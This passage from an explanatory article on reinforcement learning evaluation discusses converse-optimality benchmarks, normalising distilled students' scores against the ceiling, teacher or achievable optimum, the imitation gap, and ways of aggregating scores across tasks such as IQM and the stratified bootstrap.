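where $f$ is the drift (what the system does without any action) and $g$ determines how the action $a$ affects it. The construction has four steps. A made-up cart at distance $s$ from a target shows how they work, without noise or discounting.

1. **Choose the value function.** The optimal value function $V^*(s)$ is the lowest total future cost from state $s$. The designer sets it to $s^\top P s$ and sets the cost per step to $s^\top Q s+a^\top R a$, where $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are matrices and $P$ is larger than $Q$. For the cart, take $P=2$, $Q=1$ and $R=2$, so the lowest total cost from distance $s$ should be $2s^2$.
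2. **Derive the dynamics.** The drift has to make the chosen value function correct. One solution is

$$f(s)=H(s)^{-1/2}\,S(s)\,(P-Q)^{1/2}s,\qquad H(s)=\left(P^{-1}+g(s)R^{-1}g(s)^\top\right)^{-1}$$

   Here $S(s)$ can be any rotation, even one that changes with the state. Designers use this freedom to add complicated motion without changing $V^*$. For the cart with $g=1$, $H$ is 1 and $f(s)=s$ is a solution, so the cart stays where it is unless something moves it. The optimal action follows from the same matrices and is $-s/2$, which halves the distance at every step.
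3. **Check the Bellman residual.** This is the cost of taking an action now and behaving optimally afterwards, minus the claimed optimal cost:

$$\mathcal{R}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]-V^*(s)$$

   $s'$ is the next state. If the residual is zero for the claimed optimal action and never negative for any other, the claim is correct. For the cart it equals $(s+2a)^2$, which is zero only at $a=-s/2$. For larger systems, a program computes the residual on a grid of states and rejects any task where it exceeds a small tolerance. It also checks that the best action is unique and that the system stays stable under the optimal policy.
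4. **Measure the optimality gap.** The learning algorithm trains without access to $V^*$ or the optimal policy. Its gap is then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^T V^*(s_T)\right]-V^*(s_0)}{|V^*(s_0)|+\epsilon}$$

The term $\gamma^T V^*(s_T)$ accounts for costs after the test ends, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the cart starts at a distance of 1 from the target, its optimal cost is 2. A policy that jumps straight to the target has a cost of 3, so its gap is 0.5. A policy that does nothing for ten steps has a cost of 10 plus a future cost of 2, so its gap is 5.

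Ibrahim and colleagues built two families of tasks this way. One is a jointed arm on which torque has less effect as a joint turns away from its central position. The other is a vehicle whose commands take effect with a delay. Ouerdane and colleagues added a quadrotor that amplifies large commands and flies in gusts. They report gaps for five standard reinforcement learning algorithms, shown here as positive numbers:

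| Algorithm | Arm, random starts | Arm, fixed start | Vehicle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 64.6 | 15.8 | 0.59 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 | 0.61 |
| TD3 | 58.5 | 1,530 | 12,200 | 0.76 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 | 1.44 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 | 2.18 |

On the vehicle, PPO's gap of 15.8 means that its cost was almost 17 times the optimal cost, although Ouerdane and colleagues describe it as near the optimum. An ordinary benchmark would have shown only that PPO did much better than the other algorithms. On the quadrotor, the best algorithms had costs about 60% above the optimum.

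PPO's excess cost was only about 3 units on the vehicle and about 4,080 on the arm with a fixed start, yet its relative gap on the arm was just four times as large. This suggests that the optimal cost on the vehicle is close to zero, so dividing by it turns even modest errors into large relative gaps. PPO and A2C also got considerably more training steps on the vehicle than the other three, but A2C still performed poorly. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling test trajectories, so they don't measure how much the results would change with new training seeds.

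As on ordinary benchmarks, the ranking of algorithms depends on the task. In a further test, Ouerdane and colleagues built small two-dimensional tasks, most with an optimal action that jumps at a boundary, and trained each algorithm for only 30,000 steps. SAC had the smallest gap at 1.05, while PPO's was 5.14.

The main limitation is that the method can't find the optimum of an existing robot simulator, so it can't supply $R_{\max}$ for students A and B. It can only produce a task for a chosen optimum. The arm's equations contain terms that resemble gravity and coupling between joints, but the designers chose those terms to fit $V^*$, not to model a real arm. The arm, vehicle and quadrotor tasks have quadratic costs and noise that is independent from step to step, and none involves feet striking the ground. Ouerdane and colleagues present good results on such tasks as a diagnosis of the algorithm,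 not as evidence that it is ready for a real robot.

Converse optimality could still help with distillation by providing a known optimal policy to use as the teacher. Any gap from the best possible score would then come from the student and its training. The published experiments train only from reward, so this is untested.

### What a paper should state about its reference

Here are the floor-subtracted scores of the same ten training runs under four of the references above, with a floor of 6 throughout:

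| Reference | $R_{\max}$ | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bound times steps | 30 | 0.821 | 0.775 |
| Estimated achievable optimum | 28 | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| Teacher | 27 | 0.938 | 0.886 |
| Best student run | 26.4 | 0.966 | 0.912 |

Student B measured against the best run looks better than student A measured against the achievable optimum. To let others recompute a score, a paper should print $R_{\max}$ and the floor as numbers, along with the raw seed scores, the simulator version and whether the rewards are discounted. The rest depends on the kind of reference:

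- For a reward bound, the paper needs every reward term and weight, the step length, the episode length and the conditions that end an episode early.
- For a best observed score, it needs the number of runs and methods behind the maximum, and whether the winning policy went through a second evaluation.
- For an expert or a controller, it needs the training or design method, the inputs that the policy receives, and the number of runs and evaluation episodes behind its score. Releasing the policy itself is better still.
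- For a constructed task, Ouerdane and colleagues list the task parameters, the random seeds, the tolerances of the checks, the starting states and noise used in testing, and the scripts that compute the metrics.

If a paper reports the floor and $R_{\max}$, a reader can undo the normalisation. For example, if student A's normalised score is 0.895 with a floor of 6 and a reference of 28, the raw score is $6+0.895\times 22\approx 25.7$, and the normalised score against the 30-point ceiling is $19.7/24\approx 0.821$.

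## Should a student be measured against the task, its teacher or its own sensors?

Student A averages 25.7 points over its five runs. There are three sensible denominators for turning that into a share, and each answers a different question:

| Denominator | Points | Question | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 30 | How well does the robot do the task? | 0.857 | 0.820 |
| Teacher | 27 | How much of the teacher's skill survived distillation? | 0.952 | 0.911 |
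| Achievable optimum with the students' sensors | 26.5 | How good is the distillation method? | 0.970 | 0.928 |

The earlier estimate of 28 for the achievable optimum didn't allow for anything the students' sensors miss. Suppose that no policy with those sensors can average more than 26.5, a new invented number.

Student A is 4.3 points short of the ceiling, and the reference values split that shortfall into parts:

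- 2.0 points (30 to 28) are out of reach for any policy.
- 1.0 point (28 to 27) is what the teacher failed to learn.
- 0.5 points (27 to 26.5) require information that the students don't have.
- 0.8 points (26.5 to 25.7) are what a better distillation method could recover. For B, this part is 1.9 points.

The references don't always rank in this order. If the teacher earned only 24 points, the students' sensors would allow a higher score, and a good student could beat its teacher.

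A is 4.5% ahead of B under all three denominators because they share a task and a teacher. The choice of denominator matters when tasks or teachers differ. A's three shares are 0.821, 0.938 and 0.961 after subtracting the floor of 6.

### Why some teachers are impossible to copy

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, explain the imitation gap with two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that look identical to the student but not to the teacher:

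$$o(s_1)=o(s_2)\qquad\text{but}\qquad a^{T}(s_1)\neq a^{T}(s_2)$$

Here $o(s)$ is what the student observes in state $s$, and $a^{T}(s)$ is how the teacher acts there. The student acts only on its observation, so it must act the same way in both states. The teacher acts differently in them, so the student can't match it in both, however much data it gets or however large its network is. The gap is certain to vanish only if the teacher acts the same way in all states that look the same to the student. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove a similar result and give a condition under which distillation works.

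Suppose a hole is hidden in tall grass. The teacher knows the exact ground and steps to whichever side of the hole is firm, left or right. A student that sees only grass and trains on squared error learns the average of the two actions, which is roughly a step straight into the hole.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) reduces the problem to a single choice between two doors, each of which is correct half the time. The reward for choosing correctly is 2 for the left door and 1 for the right, and a wrong choice earns nothing. Only the teacher knows which door is correct.

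| Policy | Average reward | Share of teacher | Share of achievable optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.5 | 1.00 | – |
| Student that always opens the left door | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Student that imitates the teacher | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The imitating student opens each door half the time because that is how often the teacher opens it. Of its 0.75 loss, 0.5 comes from not knowing the correct door, and no training method can recover that part. The other 0.25 comes from copying how often the teacher picks each door without learning what each door is worth. Even the best possible student scores only 0.67 when measured against the teacher.

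The loss can be much larger if the student needs to gather information first. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a related game in which one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and listening at the doors loses 1. The expert never listens because it already knows where the tiger is. A student that copies it therefore guesses, and averages −45 points before discounting. With perfect hearing, a student that listens first earns about 9.

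Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly between pillars. The teacher received the position of every pillar, so it didn't need to point the camera in the direction of flight, but its student had only the camera. The teachers succeeded in more than 98% of flights. Students succeeded in 5% when they learned from recordings and in 8% with DAgger, averaged over three training runs. The researchers then penalised the teacher for actions that the student couldn't predict. The teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and its students succeeded in 46% of flights.

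### A bound on the loss

A general formula limits how much reward a student can lose. Xu, Li and Yu prove it in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020):

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)\le\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

$J$ is the expected discounted reward of the teacher or the student. Unlike in the earlier sections, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward that a single step can give. $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the average KL divergence between the teacher's and student's action distributions. The average is over the states that the teacher visits, with later states counting for less, so a loss measured on the student's states can't be used as $\epsilon$. The limit also has to hold for the teacher's whole distribution of states, not only for a finite training set.

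The door game has a single step, so $\gamma=0$, and its largest reward is 2. The imitating student gives the teacher's chosen door a probability of one half, so the KL divergence is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the lowest average any student can achieve. The bound is therefore $2\sqrt2\times2\times\sqrt{0.69}\approx4.7$. This is correct, but about six times the actual loss of 0.75.

The bound is far looser for the invented walking task. Each step earns at most 0.03 points, and suppose the penalties never push a step below −0.03. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is then about $849\sqrt\epsilon$. If the student misses each of the 12 joint targets by half a degree, and both policies are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, $\epsilon$ is about 0.011 and the bound is about 91 points. But discounted totals must lie between −3 and 3, so no student could lose more than 6 points. To bring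 the bound below 6, the student would have to match each joint target to within about 0.03 degrees.

A better proof wouldn't fix this in general, because Xu, Li and Yu construct a task in which the loss does grow with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ (100 steps here). A student may lose much less on an ordinary walking task than in their worst case, but the formula doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers have to run the student to measure its loss.

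### Scores with and without the gap

Mammadov and colleagues ran such tests for several distillation methods on four simulated tasks:

- **Corners:** the agent must reach one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knows which.
- **TunnelVision:** the agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it.
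- **CollectHealth:** the agent collects five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, and the student has a camera.
- **QuarterCheetah:** a simulated two-legged body runs as fast as it can. The student sees only the right half of the image.

Their own method, RAIL, keeps the teacher from using private information. While the teacher trains, two encoder networks learn to turn the teacher's and the student's observations of the same state into nearly the same code. One policy acts on this code, so distillation only requires swapping the teacher's encoder for the student's. The task reward does not update the encoders. In a separate test where it did, private information leaked in and the student succeeded in only 28% of episodes on Corners.

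The table gives the teacher's score followed by the student's, averaged over five training seeds with 100 test environments each. Scores are success rates for the first three tasks and episode reward for QuarterCheetah.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 1.00 / 0.24 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.28 | 2,187 / −268 |
| DAgger | 1.00 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.84 | 2,187 / −484 |
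| COSIL (reward plus imitation) | 1.00 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 2,187 / −308 |
| SITT (Messikommer and colleagues' method) | 0.93 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.49 | 963 / 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 2,628 / 2,510 |
| Reward only, student's observations, no teacher | – / 1.00 | – / 1.00 | – / 0.78 | – / 1,824 |

The last row is the most useful for choosing a denominator. A policy with the student's observations and no teacher solved Corners and TunnelVision every time, so the missing information didn't make these tasks impossible. The imitating students failed because their teachers solved the tasks in ways the students couldn't copy. In a control experiment, Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, or the full image in QuarterCheetah. All four other methods then matched their teachers on the first three tasks. On QuarterCheetah,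 the student that learned from recordings earned 2,113 points, against −268 with half the image.

A student can have a success rate of 1.00 and still earn less reward than its teacher because of its sensors. In Corners, each step subtracts 0.01 points and reaching the target earns 1. The teacher walks straight to the target corner in 4 steps and earns 0.96. The best a student can do with its sensors is try the corners one after another. It always reaches the target, but it takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 steps, so it earns 0.84 on average, an eighth less than the teacher.

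The gap between teacher and student can be misleading. On QuarterCheetah, SITT's gap is 242 points, compared with DAgger's 2,671, and its student keeps 75% of its teacher's reward. But SITT's penalty also weakened the teacher, and the student's 721 points are far below the 1,824 that a policy earned with no teacher. Even within RAIL, a smaller gap can come with a lower reward. When Mammadov and colleagues removed one training term, the student kept 99.6% of its teacher's reward, up from 95.5% with the full method, but its mean reward was 2,343 points, against 2,510. The standard deviations across five runs were 247 and 72, so this difference is uncertain, and there is no evidence here that the version with the smaller gap is better.

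### Students that beat their teachers

Throughout the main comparison in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler divides the student's score by the teacher's. The comparison covers 11 Atari games, four randomly generated games from the Procgen benchmark and four simulated bodies. For each of these 19 tasks, Spigler trained five teachers from different seeds. Each teacher then taught nine students, one for every combination of three network sizes and three distillation methods, for a total of 95 teachers and 855 students. The small networks had about a quarter of the teacher's weights, and the large ones had roughly three to seven times as many as the teacher.

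Two of the methods are the teacher-driven and student-driven distillation described earlier. The new method, PPD, is also student-driven but adds the task reward. It trains the student using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, with a penalty for diverging from the teacher.

Spigler divided each student's score by the score of the teacher it learned from. Teachers from different seeds differ in quality, so dividing by the average teacher's score would make the students of a lucky teacher look better than they are. The table gives these fractions, combined across tasks and seeds with a geometric interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the extremes.

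| Tasks | Student size | Teacher-driven | Student-driven | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Smaller | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| | Same | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| | Larger | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Procgen, unseen levels | Smaller | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| | Same | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| | Larger | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Simulated bodies | Smaller | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Same | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
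| | Larger | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Atari, the large PPD students beat their teachers by 10% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). Their 4% lead on Procgen is less certain, with an interval from −2% to 8%. Learning from the reward can't be the whole explanation, since large students that only imitated their teachers also beat them on Atari. Spigler found that larger students generally did better. The teachers also had plenty of room for improvement, which probably helped.

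Spigler prints the raw scores in an appendix, with the game scores scaled so that random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1. The Seaquest teachers averaged 0.04, and so did every kind of student. A Seaquest student can therefore match its teacher and still play barely better than random. On Demon Attack the teachers averaged 4.45 and the small PPD students 11.61, or 2.6 times as much. The averages across the simulated bodies hide a failure on the humanoid, where small teacher-driven students earned 3,747 points, only 83% of their teachers' 4,540.

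The Procgen results also depend on which levels Spigler used for testing. The large PPD students achieved 0.95 of their teachers' score on the training levels and 1.04 on unseen levels. The students' average raw score was lower on the unseen levels in all four games, but the teachers' fell further.

### How a weak teacher flatters its students

Spigler also damaged some teachers on purpose, by adding random noise to their weights, and trained large students from them on four Atari games and the four Procgen games. This time the denominator was the original, undamaged teacher:

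| | Damaged teacher | Teacher-driven | Student-driven | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Procgen | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The Atari averages in the appendix are slightly different, at 0.42 for the damaged teacher and 0.69 for PPD, but the pattern is the same. Students that only imitated scored close to the damaged teacher, while PPD students recovered part of the lost performance by learning from the reward.

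If Spigler had divided by the damaged teacher's score, PPD's Atari score would have been about 0.64/0.34 = 1.9, compared with 1.16 for students of the undamaged teachers on the same four games. Damaging the teacher would have appeared to improve distillation by more than 60%, although the students' performance fell by almost half.

This can happen without anyone deliberately weakening the teacher. Suppose a student with A's design learned from a half-trained teacher that earns 20 points, and itself earned 19.8. It would score 0.99 against that teacher, higher than the real A's 0.952, despite earning 5.9 points less. Readers can spot this only if the paper reports the teacher's raw score.

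Raising the teacher's score doesn't always improve the student either. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) found on simulated walking tasks that teachers trained with extra motor noise can produce better students than teachers trained for the exact target conditions. If the noise also makes the teacher more cautious and lowers its score, the student's score as a share of the teacher's rises partly because the student is better and partly because the teacher is worse.

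### Which denominator to use

The task's maximum reward is the best reference for someone who wants to know how well the robot will do its job. It requires no training, and using a weaker teacher can't raise the student's normalised score. However, it counts every shortfall against the student, including those caused by physics and the student's sensors. Tasks like QuarterCheetah also have no fixed maximum, because reward grows with speed.

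Dividing a student's reward by its teacher's is convenient because the teacher already exists, and it makes tasks with very different reward scales comparable. It works best when teacher and student receive the same observations. In *UniLegs*, Xi, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate teacher for each of five robots with four, six or eight legs and distilled them all into one network, which reached 94.47% of the teachers' reward on average. The teachers' action networks used only the robots' own sensors, so the 5.5% shortfall probably comes from distillation and from sharing one network between five bodies. For a sixth robot that the student had never encountered, Xi and colleagues trained an expert only to provide the denominator, and the student reached 72.64% of the expert's reward. With a privileged teacher, the same percentage would combine the loss from distillation with the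 loss from missing information.

Dividing a student's reward by its teacher's is a poor way to compare methods that change the teacher, such as SITT and RAIL, because each method then has its own scale. The simplest fix is to divide every student's reward by the same number. Dividing by 2,187, the reward of the ordinary QuarterCheetah teacher, gives 1.15 for RAIL's student and 0.33 for SITT's.

The fairest benchmark for a distillation method is the best score achievable from the student's observations, but it is usually unknown. Ouerdane and colleagues point out that using the optimal score of a policy that sees the full state would mix learning errors with the reward lost to missing information. Researchers can get a lower bound by training a policy from reward alone on the student's observations, but this can be far too low. In QuarterCheetah, that policy earned 1,824 points, while RAIL's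 student earned 38% more with the same half image.

An alternative is to report a range. In the invented example, student A's best run earned 26.4 points, so the optimum with those sensors is at least about 26.4. The upper limit is 28, the estimated score of a policy with perfect information. A's share of the achievable optimum therefore lies between 0.918 and 0.973, and B's between 0.879 and 0.932. The ranges overlap, but A's share is higher than B's for any given optimum.

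Reporting raw scores lets readers choose the denominator. *APEX* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot that climbs onto high platforms, gives the success rates of both teachers and student for four skills, measured in 1,000 parallel simulations. The teacher succeeds 98.8% of the time and the student 98.6% for climbing up, and the rates for climbing down are 99.9% and 99.0%. A study that reports episode reward can do the same by giving the ceiling, the teacher's mean, each student's mean and the mean of a policy trained on the student's observations without a teacher.

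## How should normalised scores be combined across tasks?

Suppose students A and B also learn another invented task, climbing, from a different teacher. The ceiling for climbing is 1,000 points, and a policy that stands still scores 0.

| | Walking | Climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 30 | 1,000 |
| Teacher | 27 | 600 |
| Student A | 25.7 | 540 |
| Student B | 24.6 | 570 |

A is better at walking and B is better at climbing. Papers that cover many tasks usually want one number per method, because readers struggle to compare methods across a table of 26 games. An average of raw rewards would mostly measure climbing, so researchers normalise each task's score first:

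| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of the ceiling | 0.698 | 0.695 |
| Mean share of the teacher | 0.926 | 0.931 |

A is ahead on one row and B on the other, although the robots behaved the same way in both. The mean of the ratios is a weighted sum of raw rewards:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{R_m}{D_m}$$

Averaging the normalised scores $R_m/D_m$ over $M$ tasks, where $R_m$ is the reward on task $m$ and $D_m$ is the denominator, gives each point of reward on task $m$ a weight of $1/(M D_m)$, so the denominators set the weights. With ceilings as denominators, a walking point is worth about 33 climbing points. With teacher scores, it is worth only about 22, because the climbing teacher reaches just 60% of its ceiling and dividing by its lower score gives climbing more weight. A comes out ahead when a walking point is worth more than 30/1.1 ≈ 27 climbing points, so it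 is ahead with ceilings and behind with teacher scores.

Subtracting the walking floor of 6 points puts A ahead under both denominators, by 0.680 to 0.673 and by 0.919 to 0.918. All of these gaps are tiny compared with the variation between runs. Judging B by its worst walking run instead of its best would lower its mean share of the ceiling by 0.045.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write an aggregate score as a weighted sum over tasks and over the baseline algorithms used as denominators. They warn that the choice of weights can put a method in first place. To prevent this, they use a game in which one player picks algorithms and an opponent picks the weights that make those algorithms look worst. At equilibrium, no algorithm can rank first just because the weights suit it. The resulting scores are more uncertain than under equal weights. With 100 runs per task, their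 95% confidence intervals were 0.183 wide on average, compared with 0.150.

A task can also get more weight simply because it has more test conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games, and some games have more modified versions than others. It first averages the scores across each game's versions, so that a game with many versions doesn't count for more.

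### Seven summaries

Let $x_{m,n}$ be the normalised score of run $n$ on task $m$, with $N$ runs per task, and let $\bar x_m$ be the mean score on task $m$. The table shows six ways to combine the scores of an invented student with one run on each of eight tasks, scoring 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 4.6.

| Summary | Procedure | Result | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bar x_m$ | 1.00 | How evenly the score is spread. One task supplies 58% of it here. |
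| Median | Middle value of the task means | 0.65 | The size of every score except the middle one or two |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Pool all $MN$ run scores, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest | 0.60 | How bad the worst quarter is and how good the best quarter is |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_m \bar x_m\right)^{1/M}$ | 0 | All the other scores, once one task has a score of 0 |
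| Optimality gap (lower is better) | $\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n}\max(1-x_{m,n},\,0)$ | 0.45 | Any improvement above 1 |
| Performance profile | For every threshold $\tau$, the share of runs that score above $\tau$ | 0.625 at $\tau=0.5$ | Which tasks the scores came from |

If the scores of 0.1 and 0.3 both dropped to 0, the median would stay at 0.65, while the IQM would fall to 0.525 and the optimality gap would grow to 0.50. If the score of 4.6 doubled, only the mean and the part of the performance profile above 4.6 would change.

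Several of the other summaries can be calculated from the performance profile. If no score is negative, the area under the profile curve is the mean, and the area above it, up to a threshold of 1, is the optimality gap. A method whose curve is higher everywhere is better at every threshold, but when two curves cross, the profile doesn't show which method is better overall.

The seventh summary, the probability of improvement, compares two methods directly. It is the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y on a randomly chosen task:

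$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{W_m+\tfrac{1}{2}T_m}{N_X N_Y}$$

X and Y have $N_X$ and $N_Y$ runs on each task. When every run of X is paired with every run of Y on task $m$, X scores higher in $W_m$ pairs and ties in $T_m$. In walking, A and B have five runs each, which make 25 pairs. A wins 20 and ties one, so the probability is 0.82, counting the tie as half a win. If B won every pair in climbing, the average over both tasks would be 0.41. This summary ignores the size of the improvement, so beating a method by 1% on every run counts the same as beating it by 100%.

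### Geometric means of ratios to a teacher

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), an article about computer benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean for normalised results. The denominators separate from the scores:

$$\left(\prod_m \frac{R_m}{D_m}\right)^{1/M}=\frac{\left(\prod_m R_m\right)^{1/M}}{\left(\prod_m D_m\right)^{1/M}}$$

As long as all students share the same denominators, the choice of denominators can't affect their ranking. Student B beats student A by 0.5% whether the denominators are the ceilings (0.684 to 0.680) or the teachers' scores (0.930 to 0.926).

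Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, makes the same point about processor benchmarks and says the geometric mean is appropriate when equal *relative* changes matter equally. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 then counts the same as going from 0.5 to 1.0. The geometric mean suits a distillation study that measures what fraction of each teacher's skill survived, but it is less suitable if the robot's job depends on the total reward.

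The choice of average can make a large difference. Rusu and colleagues trained one student on ten Atari games and reported a geometric mean of 89.3% of the teachers' scores. The arithmetic mean of the same percentages is 97.3%. The gap comes mainly from Space Invaders, where the student kept only 32% of the teacher's score. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) also uses the geometric mean and reports 94% for medium-sized students and 85% for small ones.

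The geometric mean does not work when a student scores zero or less, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero and negative ratios can make it undefined. In the experiments of Mammadov and colleagues, one student never succeeded at TunnelVision, and three students had negative rewards on QuarterCheetah. Adding a small constant to every score avoids an error when computing the mean, but the ranking may then depend on the constant. Scores just above zero are also a problem, because a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the mean by the same factor as a drop from 1.0 to 0.5.

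Nor does the geometric mean cancel floors. Once the 6-point walking floor is subtracted, A leads B by 0.2%.

### The study of 100 runs per game

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how much published rankings in reinforcement learning depended on luck. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, introduced the field to the IQM, the optimality gap, the probability of improvement and a version of the performance profile.

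Agarwal and colleagues ran their main test on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which each agent gets only two to three hours of play. Most papers had trained each algorithm three or five times per game and reported the median human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for an average human. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms and one variant 100 times on every game, and one of these six another 100 times. The 18,200 runs took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of computing on a single graphics card. They then drew small random samples from these runs, treated each sample as a separate paper, and recalculated the median.

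The medians varied so much that a different set of runs could have changed the published conclusions. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger study suggests that DER may be better. Small samples also biased the median. The expected median for SPR, another algorithm, differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, while its average lead over a rival was 0.08. The IQM was much less biased. Between 3 and 100 runs, SPR's expected IQM differed by 0.006, compared with 0.05 for its expected median.

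In another test, the researchers compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Detection took fewer runs with the IQM.

Some rankings resulted from scoring algorithms by different rules. The CURL paper reported the highest of ten evaluations during training, while other papers averaged the scores at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result. Some work still uses maximums. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* takes the best evaluation score within each seed and task before averaging. It does this for every method, which is fairer, but methods with erratic scores still gain the most.

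The published rankings were also unreliable on other benchmarks. On six DeepMind Control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. On the 16 Procgen games, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which it had supposedly surpassed. Papers on Procgen also tended to divide each score by that of the standard algorithm PPO, which let a few games dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend rescaling scores using each game's estimated minimum and maximum.

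### The stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a confidence interval for every aggregate score. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, simulates repeating the experiment by drawing again from the runs that already exist:

1. For one task, draw $N$ scores at random from its $N$ runs, putting each score back after drawing it. For A's walking runs, a draw might be 26.4, 24.9, 24.9, 25.3 and 26.1.
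2. Do the same for every other task, always drawing from that task's own runs.
3. Normalise the drawn scores if they are still raw, and calculate the aggregate, such as the IQM.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for aggregate scores.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Stratified sampling, which draws runs separately for each task, keeps the mixture of tasks constant. Otherwise, some simulated experiments would contain mostly walking runs and others mostly climbing runs. Pooling the tasks also provides more data, since five runs on 26 games give 130 scores. The interval can still be too narrow when there are very few runs per task.

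The interval estimates what would happen with new runs on the same tasks. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the tasks to estimate what would happen on a different set of games, and the intervals became much wider. The interval also does not show how much individual runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that it shrinks as researchers add runs, while the spread between runs does not.

### How researchers use and criticise these tools now

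These tools have become standard. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports the IQM and performance profiles for 26 Atari games with five seeds each. In distillation, Spigler plots learning curves as the IQM over five seeds. Critics have mostly focused on what the IQM leaves out.

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the best and worst quarters of the runs to remove lucky and unlucky seeds. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that on Atari 100k it removes whole games instead. With five runs per game, almost all runs of Boxing and Krull land in the top quarter, and almost all runs of Seaquest and Private Eye land in the bottom one. A method could therefore improve a lot on Seaquest without changing its IQM. Conversely, the optimality gap ignores all progress beyond human level.

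Lim and colleagues also show that a high average can hide poor results on some games. The agent DIAMOND had the best mean human-normalised score, 1.46, but was the worst of the compared agents on the 13 games that agents find hardest relative to humans. They propose averaging the scores within the 13 hard games and the 13 easy ones, and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. If two methods score (0.1, 11) and (0.2, 10) on the two groups, the arithmetic mean ranks the first higher, at 5.55 to 5.1, while the harmonic mean ranks the second higher, at 0.39 to 0.20. They don't take the harmonic mean over all 26 games because some scores are zero or negative. Their measure also depends on how they divided the games. They did this by whether four earlier agents averaged more than 75% of the human score.

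*SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, shows how the IQM's trimming can hide failed runs. One version of its method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median on one measure, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. *SUN* still treats the IQM as the better guide to typical performance. Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean for finding methods that work reliably on every task, since it includes the worst runs. The mean seems like the better choice for a robot that might fall over.

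The set of tasks can matter as much as the summary. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. The algorithm ACT came first on the full suite of 57 continuous-control datasets, by both IQM and optimality gap. The researchers then drew thousands of random subsets and checked how often a different algorithm won by both measures:

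| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

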